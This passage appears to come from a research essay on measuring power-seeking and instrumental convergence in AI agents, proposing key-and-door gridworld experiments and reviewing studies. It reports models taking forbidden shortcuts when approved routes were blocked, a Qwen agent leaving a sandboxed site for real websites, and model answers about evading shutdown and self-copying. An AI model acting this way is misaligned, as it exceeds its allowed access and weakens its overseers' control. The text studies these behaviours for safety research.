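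These predictions assume that the agent's world model distinguishes working keys from useless ones. If it doesn't, the agent may take a useless key by mistake, so the experimenter should first check that the model predicts the door opening with the right key and staying shut with the wrong one. If the working key is blue and the useless one red, swapping the colors in half of the training runs also helps, in case the agent comes to prefer a color.

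**Goals.** The experiment needs more than one goal, because instrumental behavior involves means that serve many goals. The experimenter should place goals at random on both sides of the door, include places to avoid as well as places to reach, and calculate the best action for each. The experimenter can then compare how often the agent takes the key with how often its goals justify taking it. To test option value, the experimenter can leave the door on the route open but warn the agent that it may later get a goal in a locked room. If the agent takes the key only when warned, that would show that it keeps options for goals it doesn't yet have.

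**Planning horizon.** A planner that searches only 10 steps ahead, with no learned estimate of the value of later states, should ignore a key that is 15 steps from the door. If the experimenter extends the search to 20 steps without retraining anything and the agent begins to take the key, foresight is by far the most likely reason.

An experiment needs an equally capable comparison agent, because more capable agents often have higher power scores whatever their tendencies. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* reports that removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered effective empowerment in a gridworld from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. In the experiment with the key, a good comparison agent would have the same planner and world model, except that the experimenter would overwrite one prediction so that the agent never expects the key to open the door. It would also reach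 ordinary goals equally fast. If both agents take the key equally often, they aren't taking it because it opens the door.

An experiment should measure power separately from the reward used in training. If training rewarded the agent for empowerment, high empowerment shows only that the training worked. Ji and colleagues trained their agent that fetched a key in a gridworld this way. For an independent check, experimenters can interrupt runs at random moments, give the agent a new random goal and record how much reward it earns. Averaged over many goals and suitably rescaled, this reward estimates the POWER that the agent can actually use. The estimate doesn't depend on the latent space in which the agent plans.

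### The closest experiments so far

The office tasks in *Instrumental Choices* come closest to the comparison between fitting and useless keys. Models took a permitted shortcut much more often when it helped with the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also made the approved route impossible in some runs, which raised the rate of forbidden shortcuts from 4 to 37 out of 210. Telling the models that success was critical did not change the rate. A review of the transcripts supported 83 cases, and in 74 of them the model had tried the approved route first.

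These results suggest that the models took shortcuts in order to finish the task. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 counted shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Differences in basic ability are unlikely to explain much of this variation, because the ten models together completed 98.9% of the tasks when the approved route was open.

The study gave each task one fixed goal, so it doesn't test whether agents with different goals would converge on the same means. The tasks were also short, and the researchers didn't vary how far ahead the models planned. When the approved route was blocked, the shortcut was the only way to finish, so taking it gave the model nothing beyond what the task required. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that blocking the route also changed which abilities a model needed, so the size of the blocking effect may be specific to these tasks.

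*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* measured control more directly. The researchers modified a website so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before they could do their tasks. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the difference between these estimates is more informative than their exact values.

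The estimator could apparently detect a gain in access without a list of which actions to look for. But every task required the login, so the test can't show whether agents would log in when they didn't need to. A matched version could include tasks that agents can finish without logging in, or credentials that open an empty page. Another test in the same paper also shows why behavior needs to be checked against goals. In 40% of its runs on a copy of Reddit, a Qwen model left for real websites, which raised its estimated empowerment while it failed its tasks.

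### Judged text and measured control

Some studies score what a model writes about power instead of what it does. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think the same 76 prompts at each of 16 stages of training. The prompts covered topics such as evading shutdown and self-copying, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers contained instrumental reasoning.

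The share of answers with such reasoning was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, then fell to 11.8% at the end. On this benchmark, more reinforcement learning did not steadily increase talk of instrumental goals.

The peak is the least certain part of this curve. A second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the labels there. Since GPT-4o labeled 46% of the answers positive, a judge whose labels had no relation to the answers would have agreed on 46% to 54%. Agreement was 88% at the end of training, but a judge that labeled every answer negative would also have agreed on 88%.

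Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that a positive label doesn't show that the model has a corresponding goal. The answers also gave the model no control over anything, so the falling rate could reflect a change only in how it writes about power, not in what it would do. Testing the same 16 versions in an environment with both fitting and useless keys would show whether their behavior followed the same curve.
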